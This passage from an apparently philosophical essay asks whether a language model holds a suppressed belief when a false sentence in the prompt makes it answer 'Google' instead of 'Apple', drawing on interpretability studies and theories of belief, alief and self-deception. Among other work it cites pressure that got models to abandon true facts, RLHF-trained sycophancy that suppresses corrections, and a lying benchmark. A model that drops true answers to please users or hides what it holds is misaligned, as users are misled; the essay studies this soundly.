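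Representationalists could accept some of these extra beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum defend the view that people automatically believe every proposition they take in and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. In some experiments, participants used information in their reasoning that the experimenters had already told them was false. On this view, a model that reads "iPhone was developed by Google" could believe it at first too. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that the view is controversial, and it covers only what someone reads or hears, so it doesn't apply to the claim that Microsoft developed the iPhone, which nobody told the model.

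This use of "belief" is also very broad. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that readers who want to reserve the word for states a person endorses on reflection can substitute "information". But with that substitution, the belief reading of the iPhone prompt becomes the claim that the model has the information that Apple developed the iPhone, which almost nobody disputes.

A better way to limit the number of beliefs is to count only what the weights store. Goldstein and Levinstein, like Chalmers, suggest that the weights would hold a model's dispositional representations. If belief requires a stored representation, "Apple" still qualifies but "Google" does not, because its link to the iPhone comes from the prompt.

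But the weights also store much that a model needn't believe, including popular myths and the plots of novels. And limiting beliefs to what the weights store excludes some good candidates. If a user mentions a nut allergy and the model then leaves nuts out of every recipe for the rest of the conversation, its information about the allergy looks as much like a belief as anything it learned in training.

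The restriction also makes the competition between pathways irrelevant to whether the model believes that Apple developed the iPhone, because the weights store the link between Apple and the iPhone whether "Apple" wins, loses or never becomes active. An experiment on the recall pathway could then show whether a belief was active, but not whether the model had it.

It seems better to require that the model reason from the content. In discussing the warehouse fire, Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that being relied on in non-hypothetical inference is enough to make a state a belief. If we also treat it as necessary, the discarded continuations and the events of a story drop out, and the nut allergy can stay. (Deciding which inferences are hypothetical is difficult for a model that may be playing along with its prompt.)

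The answer "Apple" then counts as a belief if the model relies on the fact elsewhere, for example when it explains who makes the iPhone's software or where to get one repaired. Such reliance is a reason to say that the model still believes the fact while it outputs "Google", although a dispositionalist may want to know how far that pattern extends. A score for "Apple" close behind the score for "Google" adds almost nothing to the case, because a high token score doesn't show that the model reasons from the fact.

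## Is the losing answer only a candidate that the model did not adopt?

A forward pass adds up many contributions and ends with one set of scores. On the candidate reading, belief belongs to the whole system after the sum is complete, and "Apple" was only one contribution to it. Similarly, a juror may lean towards "guilty" after the first witness and vote to acquit after the last. We wouldn't say that she secretly believes the defendant is guilty, much less that some region of her brain does.

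### A first leaning

Julia Staffel's *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* describes a detective, Fletcher, who becomes 90% confident that Fred committed a murder because the real killer has framed him. She then rechecks the evidence more carefully, notices that it doesn't fit, and ends up 2% confident. Staffel calls the 90% a *transitional* attitude, one that a person holds only until she has worked out what her evidence shows. People seldom act on transitional attitudes or build on them. On the view Staffel adopts, a full belief settles a question, so it belongs at the end of the reasoning, whereas a degree of confidence can come earlier. The candidate theorist can therefore concede that the network leaned towards "Apple" without conceding that it believed anything about Apple.

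Models that reason in writing do change course like this. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to pick a move immediately. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. We can explain these changes without supposing that the model still favoured the moves it had dropped.

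The comparison with the iPhone prompt is imperfect, because Fletcher gives up her suspicion, while the recall pathway's contribution is still in the total when "Google" wins. An input to reasoning can also be a belief, since people usually reason from beliefs. Fletcher notices that the cigarette ends at the scene have filters. She has only seen Fred smoke that brand without filters, so she becomes very confident that the cigarette ends aren't his. Staffel points out that this attitude isn't transitional, because it settles whether Fred left them, even though it is only a step towards finding the murderer. Similarly, "Apple" might be the model's settled answer to who developed the iPhone and only an input to the question of which word comes next.

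Anyone who holds that the losing answer is only a candidate needs a way to find out what the whole system believes, and a single output is not enough. In three of the grid examples, Okcu and colleagues found that the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, in a separate forward pass, that the way was blocked.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationism offers such a way, because it judges a system by its behaviour across many situations. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence of what the system believes, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't show that a speaker has changed his mind. On this theory, a pathway has no beliefs of its own, because only the whole system faces situations and acts in them. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that the theory has to treat the system as roughly rational, because otherwise any behaviour would fit some sufficiently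 bizarre set of beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked the model to choose among five levels of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision between two options, such as whether to screen the patient.

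Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, for example, the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, their formula is

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that the model answers yes. The number $\alpha_j$ sets how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and $\beta_j$, which has to be positive, sets how sharply its answer depends on $z$. Suppose that for the screening decision $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 2 (both invented). If $z$ is 0.10, the model recommends screening about 20% of the time, and if $z$ is 0.30, about 79% of the time. The even point is at a $z$ of about 0.18.

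Smolin and Wilder estimated the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They measured success with the concordance index, which extends the AUC to answers with more than two possible values. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case a second hidden number produced no detectable improvement.

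This counts against one kind of hidden belief. If one degree of belief shaped a model's reports and another shaped its decisions, the second number should have helped.

The experiment also shows that contradictory answers need not come from contradictory beliefs. Some of the prompts described the same choice in different ways. One told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, another made missing a case twice as bad as a needless screening, and a third offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. All three should have the same cut-off, but weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. Their answers still varied with the one hidden number, so a model can answer yes to one prompt and no to its equivalent without having two beliefs.

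None of this involves a losing pathway, though. Whether a particular patient has kidney disease is a judgement under uncertainty, so these cases don't set a memorised fact against a false statement in the prompt. The prompts also asked the model to reason before answering, which takes many forward passes, and Smolin and Wilder analysed only the final answers. A single number would fit these answers just as well if two pathways had competed over every token and the same one had always won.

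Interpretationism does not clearly favour the candidate reading either. Suppose that someone wrote sixteen prompts about who developed the iPhone, including Ortu and colleagues' prompt. If the other fifteen answers all pointed to Apple, the best single number for the model's degree of belief in "Apple" would be high. The answer "Google" would show only that a prompt beginning with "Redefine" is a poor measure of that belief. The model would then believe the losing answer because of how it behaves on the other prompts, rather than because of anything a researcher found in that forward pass.

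### Whose colour is it?

Someone reads that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is actually red. To answer questions about both Anna's belief and the cup's real colour, the reader has to keep "blue" in mind without believing that the cup is blue. Language models with about 7 billion parameters or more can do this too. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the mechanism that keeps the two colours separate.

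They searched for small slices of the model's activations that control its answer. To test a slice, they copied it from a run with a different colour into the current run and checked whether the answer changed to match. At the position of the colour word, they found a slice they call the *value slot*, and copying it changed the colour in the answer. However, a slice trained to control answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, roughly 90% as well. The slot seems to hold a colour without marking whether it is what Anna believes or what is true.

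The choice between the two answers happens at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a *router*. They took a slice of the model's internal state at that position from a text about someone's belief, which involved a different object and colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would have answered with the real colour. The answer changed from red, the cup's real colour, to blue, the colour Anna believes it to be, and never to the colour in the other text. A separate router did the same for reality. When they removed the matching router from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B, its correct answers about beliefs fell from 95.6% to 0%, and those about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random slice of the same size made almost no difference.

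Before the routing, the model has an active representation of "blue" that can determine its answer, but Anna, a character in a two-sentence story, is the one who believes the cup is blue. This supports the candidate reading because it shows that a content can be active and influential while its role is still open. The recall pathway's "Apple" could be in the same position, with a later step determining whether it is treated as a fact about the world or passed over. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call such rival contents "competing beliefs", but the example of Anna's cup suggests that they are not yet beliefs at this stage.

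Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe at the colour word, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it perfectly distinguished colours in the sentence about belief from colours in the sentence about reality. That position therefore does contain information about whose colour it is, even though the slice that controls the colour doesn't. Both colours also come from the prompt, and nobody has shown that a fact recalled from the weights enters the same slot. Steele and colleagues study how a model tracks Anna's beliefs, and they take no position on whether anything they found is the model's own belief.

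A minor result of theirs may be the most suggestive about the model's own view. When the prompt was just "The cup is", with no mention of Anna or of facts, the models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. A default like that is some sign of what a model takes to be true. But GPT-2 completes "iPhone was developed by", which also mentions neither a person nor facts, with "Google" when the false sentence comes first. By the same test, that answer is also some sign of what GPT-2 takes to be true.

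A companion paper makes it harder to talk about *the* result of a computation. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that similar routing handles hypothetical cases, fiction and the past. In one experiment, they also gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown things to Ben. They then looked for the slice that controlled the colour the model reported and the slice that controlled who received the object:

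| Slice copied from another run | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the colour report | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on the recipient | 32% | 100% |

An engineer could therefore make this model call a blue cup red and still have it send the cup to Anna. The two answers were less separate in a second model, Falcon3-3B, where the slice for the colour report also changed the recipient 49% of the time. Each answer is still the single result of its own calculation. But if the model would say that the cup is red and treat it as blue, "what the whole system concluded" doesn't identify a single colour.

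Information can also be active inside a model without reaching the output. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a probe can decode what a user was trying to achieve several layers before this information starts to drive the output. Models still often respond only to the literal words, and steering the activations recovers the missing response. The experiment fits both the candidate reading, on which the model represented the user's aim but never adopted it, and the belief reading, on which the model understood what the user wanted.

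### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal evidence of this sort can't settle which mental state a model is in. Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, or treating it as good enough to act on. An electrician at work may accept that every wire is live while believing that a particular one is dead. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to the next, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. But both influence behaviour, range over many subjects, and have to be fairly coherent. A representation inside a model could therefore meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and still be an acceptance.

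To tell a suppressed belief from a candidate that the model did not adopt, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede borrow an analogy from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They want researchers to observe a model's behaviour first and use what they see to form hypotheses about its internals. They also think many practical questions, such as when to trust a model's answers, don't depend on whether it really has beliefs.

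One of their examples is close to a losing answer. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on its final word in advance while a second possible rhyme still influences how it writes the line. This might suggest that the model never committed itself to the first word. Friedman and Duede reply that people plan in this way too, since someone carrying out Plan A often does it so as to leave Plan B open. An alternative can therefore shape what an agent does without the agent adopting it, which is what the candidate reading says about "Apple". (A rhyme can't be true or false, so the parallel with belief only goes so far.)

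Their distinction between acceptance and belief may work against the candidate reading. A model that outputs "Google" after "Redefine" but names Apple whenever something depends on the truth would be accepting "Google" and believing "Apple". An experimenter could make the truth matter by leaving the false sentence in the prompt and asking the model which company's shop a customer should take a broken iPhone to.

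### The answer that comes back

The main objection to the candidate reading is that, unlike a juror who has abandoned a leaning, the model still answers "Apple" when the iPhone sentence stands alone. If a juror voted to acquit but named the defendant as the culprit whenever anyone asked her outside the courtroom, we would conclude that she believed him guilty all along and look for something in the courtroom to explain her vote. The model's stored link between the iPhone and Apple remains whatever the prompt is, so anyone who defends the candidate reading has to explain why this link isn't a belief.

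One reply is that a model has beliefs only relative to a context. Wilder asks whether the believer is the model as trained, the model with an initial prompt, or the model with a whole conversation. If the believer is the model with its prompt, the one that read the false sentence is different from the one that answers "Apple" and may never have had a belief about Apple to suppress.

Some evidence supports this. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then debated the issue or read about it. Afterwards, the models'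 stated views had shifted significantly, and so had their choices, for example between disposable and reusable cutlery.

But debating and reading supply arguments and evidence, which are supposed to change beliefs, whereas the word "Redefine" supplies neither. This explanation works even less well for Qwen3-14B, which went back to the memorised capital when Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the end of the prompt. If beliefs are relative to the prompt and the output reveals them, then the words "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed what the model believed about Poland without giving it any information about Poland. Fragmentation explains the change more simply.

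Making beliefs relative to the prompt also creates a problem for interpretationists, who attribute beliefs to a system because those beliefs predict its behaviour across situations. If every change of wording creates a new believer, a belief inferred from one prompt predicts nothing about the next. Smolin and Wilder's results don't support treating each wording as a new believer. A degree of belief inferred from answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed a different piece about the same case, though usually less well.

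The candidate theorist can also say that the model has a lasting ability to answer, not a lasting belief. Staffel mentions the question of what the largest prime number below 1,000 is. She could work it out but hasn't, so the question is open for her. Similarly, a model's weights may let it produce "Apple" from a suitable prompt without it believing anything about Apple beforehand.

This account fits some losing answers. When a user's mistaken opinion redirected the search in Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model may have had only the ability to find the right answer. The iPhone prompt is different if the recall pathway retrieved "Apple", because the model didn't have to work it out from other facts. A person who names the capital of France also retrieves it from memory, and we don't think she acquired the belief at that moment. Denying that stored answers like this are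 beliefs would imply that people don't believe most of what they know.

Someone who thinks the losing answer is only a candidate might reply that people also reason from what they remember, while a small model like GPT-2 may have little more than a tendency to continue one sentence with one word. That may well be a good reason to deny that GPT-2 believes Apple developed the iPhone, but it has nothing to do with the competition between pathways, because it would apply equally when the prompt contains no false sentence and "Apple" wins.

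## Can a model be in between believing and not believing the losing answer?

A tendency to complete a particular sentence with "Apple" is one of many tendencies that go with believing that Apple developed the iPhone. Someone who believes it will also disagree with a friend who says Google did, and will take a broken iPhone to Apple's shop. A model could have some of these tendencies and lack others. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued since 2001 that people are sometimes in this position, and that insisting they either believe it or don't is then a mistake.

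### The professor who half believes

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But her black students never look bright to her. When one of them writes an excellent essay, she is more surprised than she would be if the author were white, and this bias affects her grading. She may know this about herself and wish it were different.

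On Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, a belief is a cluster of dispositions to speak, act, feel and draw conclusions in certain ways. Juliet has some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality but lacks many of the others. Gaps in the cluster can sometimes be excused. Someone who thinks the ice is thin may fail to warn another skater because he hasn't seen her, but he still believes the ice is thin. Excuses must have limits, though, or we could attribute any belief to anyone. Schwitzgebel concludes that it isn't quite right to say either that Juliet believes in equality or that she doesn't.

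He allows short answers for particular purposes. If we only want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, it is fair to say that she doesn't. But a careful general description has to give the details.

### Two contradictory beliefs or one mixed state?

Representationalists are more likely to say that Juliet has two beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2022) explains in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* that if a belief is a stored representation, it is hard to see how anyone could have half of one, but a mind can store two that contradict each other. By contrast, a person can have a disposition to some degree, such as being somewhat extraverted, but can't have the full dispositional profiles of an extravert and an introvert at once.

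When a prompt tells a model that London is the capital of Poland, a representationalist may be inclined to say that the model believes both this and the stored fact that Warsaw is the capital. A dispositionalist would look at what the model says and does in many situations and, if the results conflict, say that the model is in a single mixed state.

Schwitzgebel prefers the second description because the first depends on it. "Juliet believes both" is baffling until we add that she argues like an egalitarian but doesn't grade like one. After that, he thinks, the claim that she has two beliefs adds nothing. He also points out that the main representationalist theories require a belief to be integrated with the rest of the mind, and integration can be partial. So a representationalist could accept in-between cases too.

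Forgetting is a less dramatic example. Schwitzgebel once knew the surname of his college roommate's best friend. Later he could have picked it out from a few alternatives but would have struggled to recall it, and eventually he forgot it completely. The belief didn't disappear at any one moment. The models that ranked "Volvo" above "BMW" but hardly ever produced "Volvo" resemble the middle stage.

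The representationalists Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that stored beliefs explain behaviour, whereas a list of dispositions only describes it. Schwitzgebel replies that a deeper explanation is better only when one is available, and he compares demanding one to insisting that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E". This reply is weaker for language models, because researchers can look inside them and have found components that favour "Warsaw". Schwitzgebel could still call these components part of a representation and deny that a representation is a belief.

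*Biased by our imaginings* argues against Mandelbaum's view that people at first believe whatever they read. It argues that calling a state a belief should help explain why the state behaves as it does, and that such an unusual notion of belief loses this benefit.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's theory of belief is a form of what *AI Wellbeing* calls *wide* dispositionalism. Unlike *narrow* dispositionalism, it counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that an entity without any conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer. If language models have none, they are at best in between about everything, including the capital of France when nothing in the prompt disputes it. Calling a model in between about a losing answer would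 then not distinguish that answer from any other.

He avoids this problem by introducing *belief\**, a kind of belief that doesn't require consciousness. A language model believes\* a claim if it states it consistently when asked directly, and often when the claim is relevant to something else it is writing. It should rarely deny the claim or profess ignorance, and it should draw the obvious conclusions from it. This pattern should be fairly stable unless the model receives contrary evidence.

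In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, gave iron the wrong atomic number, then listed the elements correctly and gave cobalt as its final answer. Schwitzgebel judged that models of that time probably had no belief\* about such matters, but he found them much more consistent on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

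Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would stick to five well-established facts under pressure, without offering evidence against those facts. They used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. In some conversations, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, and the model then accepted the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some of the newer models held out longer, but Sokol and colleagues still found ways to make models reverse or suspend their answers. This shows that correct answers to plain questions are only part of the evidence for belief\*. However, one successful line of pressure doesn't show how often a model would give way, and people sometimes give way too.

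Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk in ordinary speech about robots. Suppose a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left a patient's pills, tells others the pills are there, and starts searching when it finds the drawer empty. People will say that it believed the pills were in the drawer, and most won't stop to ask whether it is conscious.

### A profile for the iPhone prompt

We can apply the same standards to the iPhone prompt. The table shows three possible profiles of a model that outputs "Google" after the false sentence. That sentence stays in the prompt in every row except the first.

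| Task | Status of the entries | Believes\* it was Apple | Mixed | Doesn't believe\* it was Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "iPhone was developed by", with no false sentence | Measured in GPT-2 | Apple | Apple | Apple |
| Complete it after the false sentence | Measured in GPT-2 | Google | Google | Google |
| Say whether the false sentence is true | Assumed | No | No | Yes |
| Say whose shop should repair an iPhone | Assumed | Apple's | Google's | Google's |
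| Reason first, then say who developed it | Assumed | Apple | Apple | Google |

The measured rows are the same in all three profiles, so we can't use them to determine which one a model has. The first row of the table also doesn't apply to almost half of GPT-2's prompts, because the true answer wasn't the model's first choice even without the false sentence. Ortu and colleagues reported that they kept only facts the model completed correctly, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 ranked the true answer first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, and Pythia in 9,137. The iPhone sentence is one of their examples of a fact that GPT-2 gets right. Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the set with stricter checks and reproduced the main findings about how the two answers compete.

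In the profile that counts as belief\*, only one answer doesn't fit. The word "Redefine" may excuse it, since the model may merely be accepting "Google". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), which applies Schwitzgebel's idea to people who think chatbots are conscious, distinguishes this kind of acceptance from in-between belief. Someone with an in-between belief may also take the claim to be true and sincerely say so.

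Some evidence bears on whether "Redefine" is a good excuse for giving the copied answer. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the word with openings such as "Fact Check" and "Verify", and separately turned the second sentence into a question. They report that these changes markedly lowered the copied answer's logit. So the wording matters, but the logit can fall and still be the highest, and an old model like GPT-2 may respond to "Verify" without treating it as an instruction.

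In the last column, the model treats Google as the developer throughout the conversation. It may have believed\* that Apple developed the iPhone until the prompt changed that, or "Apple" may only have been a habitual ending to one sentence. To find out which, an experimenter should also ask the last three questions without the false sentence. GPT-2 might well fail them even without it.

In the mixed profile, the model rejects the false sentence when asked about it but still relies on it elsewhere. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a case of this. The researchers trained a model on material that presented a false law of gravity as true, with the force falling with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, so the true law was the losing answer there. But when asked to critique a text that stated the false law, the model identified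 the law as false.

Researchers had to retrain the model to get this result, which may be important. When they put false claims into the prompt instead, models tended to abandon them under scrutiny, which suggests that the answer in the third row is "No" for many modern models. The answer in the last row could be "Yes" or "No", and Gemma and Llama differed on it in the experiment on "competing beliefs".

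Tests designed to detect only clear beliefs can miss mixed profiles. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, checks for beliefs that stay consistent across related questions. Larger models pass these checks more often. Checking for consistency is a sensible precaution in a test of lying, but a model that fails might have a mixed profile rather than no view.

### Sure of both answers

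Having a mixed profile is different from being unsure, though the two are easy to confuse. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and realises at once that he needs another route. Yet on each of the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge as usual. At his desk he would bet heavily that the bridge is closed, but in the car he drives as if he had no doubt that it's open. A 50% degree of confidence doesn't describe him in either place, since someone that unsure would check before setting off.

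The same thing can happen with a model's answers. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0% of prompts with one wording and 95% with another. Imagine a second model that gives it 47.5% of the time with either wording. Over equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, both models average

$$\frac{0 + 95}{2} = \frac{47.5 + 47.5}{2} = 47.5\%$$

Knowing the wording tells us almost everything about what Qwen3-14B will answer and nothing about what the second model will. (These percentages are shares of prompts and not degrees of confidence. A model could lose every prompt in a set by a small margin.)

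The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in such cases the degree of belief itself shifts with the context. Ben would be confident that the bridge is closed when he reads the email, but would lose that confidence on the road. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves nothing to say about a person's overall attitude, such as what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing the lawn and thinking of something else. A similar question arises about what Qwen3-14B believes about Poland while it processes a soup recipe, when the prompt contains neither wording.

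Schwitzgebel also notes that Juliet can have a biased reaction while she sincerely judges the races to be equal, which a shift from one belief to another can't explain. The closest parallel in a model is a forward pass in which both pathways are active, but both contribute to a single answer.

### Bananas

A model might reject a sentence and still rely on it because checking an answer and producing one can use different mechanisms. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Claude uses different, unconnected mechanisms for the fact that bananas are yellow and for confirming that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. The article also reports that Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, discussed this example in MIT Technology Review and compared Claude to a book with pizza as the best food on one page and pasta on another, where nobody asks what the book really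 thinks.

The original experiment supports a more limited claim. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), which Batson co-wrote, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They expected the model to work out "yellow" first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. Instead, one set of attention heads responded when the colour fitted the banana and another when it clashed. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

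Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. The mechanism for naming a banana's colour may well use the same representations of bananas and colours that the heads work on, so their evidence doesn't fully support "aren't connected". But the experiment is evidence against the simple view that the model looks up one stored sentence about bananas for every purpose.

Claude believes\* that bananas are yellow if it names the colour correctly, checks it correctly and draws the right conclusions, however many mechanisms are involved. So none of this makes it an in-between believer about bananas. But if the mechanisms are separate, a false sentence in the prompt could cause an error in one and not the other, producing a mixed profile. The comparison with a book fails here, because we can't ask a book a new question and see which page its answer agrees with.

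### Alief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler would avoid the idea of in-between belief. On her view, Juliet believes in equality, and her biased reactions are *aliefs*, automatic responses that don't change with evidence as beliefs should. Someone who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground believes the floor will hold, but has an alief that they are in danger. A losing answer in a language model could likewise be an alief, an association that still affects the scores even though the model believes something else.

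In the iPhone prompt, however, it is hard to say which answer would be the alief. Repeating a phrase that has just appeared looks like a habit, which would make the winning answer, "Google", the alief. But Gendler's test is whether a state responds to evidence. The copying pathway at least responds to what the prompt says, while the stored link to "Apple" stays the same whatever the prompt contains, so by that test the losing answer looks more like the alief.

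Schwitzgebel thinks the test doesn't divide human states neatly either. When he starts parking in a new place, the direction he automatically walks after work changes too, sometimes at once. He also suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give up their considered judgement that the races are equally intelligent if good evidence against it appeared.

He agrees with Gendler about the glass floor, because the trembling is a narrow exception to how the person otherwise thinks and acts. Juliet's bias is different because it also shapes her conclusions about particular students and job applicants. The distinction is useful for models too. "Alief" may be a reasonable name for a losing answer that only adds a little to one token's score, but if the model also draws conclusions from that answer, the answer has much more influence than an alief is supposed to have.

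### What does "in between" predict?

Describing when a model acts as if it believes an answer and when it doesn't can help a lot in predicting its behavior. Calling the model "in between" without that description helps little, and can look like a way of avoiding the question. Schwitzgebel gives the example of his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to be unstable after a print job. Telling this to a friend who wants to print her dissertation on it is more useful than telling her "yes, it's stable". Similarly, it is useful for an engineer to know that a model rejects a false sentence when asked to check it but relies on the sentence when giving directions.

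The in-between reading can also be tested. If the model believes\* that Apple developed the iPhone, it should stop answering "Google" once experimenters remove whatever excuses that answer, such as the word "Redefine", and its answers to new questions should fit Apple. If the model is in between, its answers to new questions should still be split between Apple and Google, even after the excuse is removed.

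Smolin and Wilder used a single hidden number to predict a model's answers, and their method could also test for a mixed profile. If a model has one, a single number should predict its answers poorly, and adding a second, perhaps for tasks that involve checking, should help. A second number didn't help in their experiment, but an experimenter would have to repeat the experiment with facts that the prompt contradicts.

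Even a successful test wouldn't show how mixed a profile must be before "believes" stops being the right word. Schwitzgebel accepts that there is no sharp line, and he doesn't think there is a correct metaphysics of belief to discover. He defends his use of the word on practical grounds, because he wants it to cover how people live as well as what they sincerely judge. Someone who cares mainly whether a model can recognise a falsehood might say that the mixed model in the table believes\* that Apple developed the iPhone. That person and Schwitzgebel would use the word differently but expect the same answers from the model.

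## Is the losing answer suppressed in the way a self-deceiver's belief is?

A father who insists that his son isn't using drugs, but never looks in the boy's room, may seem to know the truth and keep it from himself. If people can do this, perhaps a language model can believe the losing answer while outputting a different one. Self-deception would then be a better precedent for treating the losing answer as a belief than the Stroop task, in which people never believe that the ink is the color the word names.

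### Outvoted, inhibited or trained away

Calling an answer "suppressed" implies more than that it lost. In the invented figures for the iPhone prompt, "Apple" ended with 13 points and lost only because "Google" got 15. Suppose instead that most of the network gave "Apple" 17 points and one attention head subtracted 4. The totals would be the same, but "Apple" would have been inhibited, and deleting that head would make it the top answer.

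Real models contain components that inhibit answers, but not always the right one. GPT-2's copy-suppressing heads inhibit "Google", the answer that wins. In the study of sycophantic agreement by Chen, Ying and colleagues, asking "Are you sure?" activated heads that inhibited the right answer the model had just given.

An answer can also lose because training penalised the model for giving it. Developers often have people rate a model's replies and then adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters like replies that agree with them, the model may learn to hold back corrections. To confirm this explanation, a researcher would have to compare the model before and after RLHF, because a single forward pass doesn't show how the weights came about. The change might be a new attention head that inhibits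 corrections, or just more support for agreeing.

Outvoting and inhibition affect wrong answers as well as right ones, so neither is evidence that a model is hiding anything. A self-deceiver is usually thought to have a reason for keeping a belief out of mind. Training pressure is the closest thing to such a reason in a model.

### The voice on the tape

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, proposed four conditions for calling someone self-deceived:

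1. The person holds two contradictory beliefs.
2. The person holds them at the same time.
3. The person isn't aware of one of them.
4. The person has a motive for not being aware of it.

Gur and Sackeim looked for people who meet all four criteria in two experiments with 60 students each. Von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin describe the method in *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*. Students recorded their own voices, then heard the recordings mixed with other people's and said which were their own, while the experimenters measured a change in the skin's electrical properties that goes with arousal. Everyone's skin reacted more strongly to their own voice. Sometimes a student said that a voice wasn't hers while her skin reacted as if it was, and Gur and Sackeim took this to show that she held both beliefs. In interviews afterwards, very few students could say whether they had made mistakes.

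To test for a motive, Gur and Sackeim used a questionnaire about how unpleasant people find it to confront themselves, and in the second experiment they made some students feel that they had failed and others that they had succeeded. The students made to feel they had failed denied their own voice more often, while those made to feel they had succeeded more often claimed someone else's voice as their own.

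This is the closest human parallel to a probe that finds "Warsaw" in a model that outputs "London". An internal measurement indicates one answer, the person gives another, and the experimenters treat both as beliefs.

Douglas and Gibbins challenged this interpretation in 1983. According to *Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998), they got similar results with the voices of people the listeners knew. In *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), they repeat that the results are almost exactly the same when the voice isn't the listener's own. Few students would have a motive to deceive themselves about hearing a friend. The skin may just react to familiar voices, and a student can believe without contradiction that a voice is familiar and isn't hers.

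Gur and Sackeim replied that their case also rests on the evidence about motives. Gibbins and Douglas thought that other explanations fitted that evidence too. A shifted cut-off, like the one behind the small model that always answered YES, would be enough to explain it. Students who have just failed might need more evidence before they say a voice is theirs, and so miss their own voice more often, while students who have just succeeded might need less and claim more voices that aren't theirs. Mood would then have changed the students' answers without giving them a second belief.

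### Self-deception without a buried belief

The philosopher Mele thinks people are wrong to model self-deception, as they usually do, on one person lying to another. Since a liar knows the truth and the victim doesn't, a person who lies to himself would have to believe both the truth and the lie. Mele argues that ordinary self-deception doesn't require both beliefs. He offers four conditions that are together sufficient for it: the person comes to hold a false belief, a motive biases how she handles the relevant evidence, this bias produces the belief in a normal way, and the evidence she has better supports the opposite belief.

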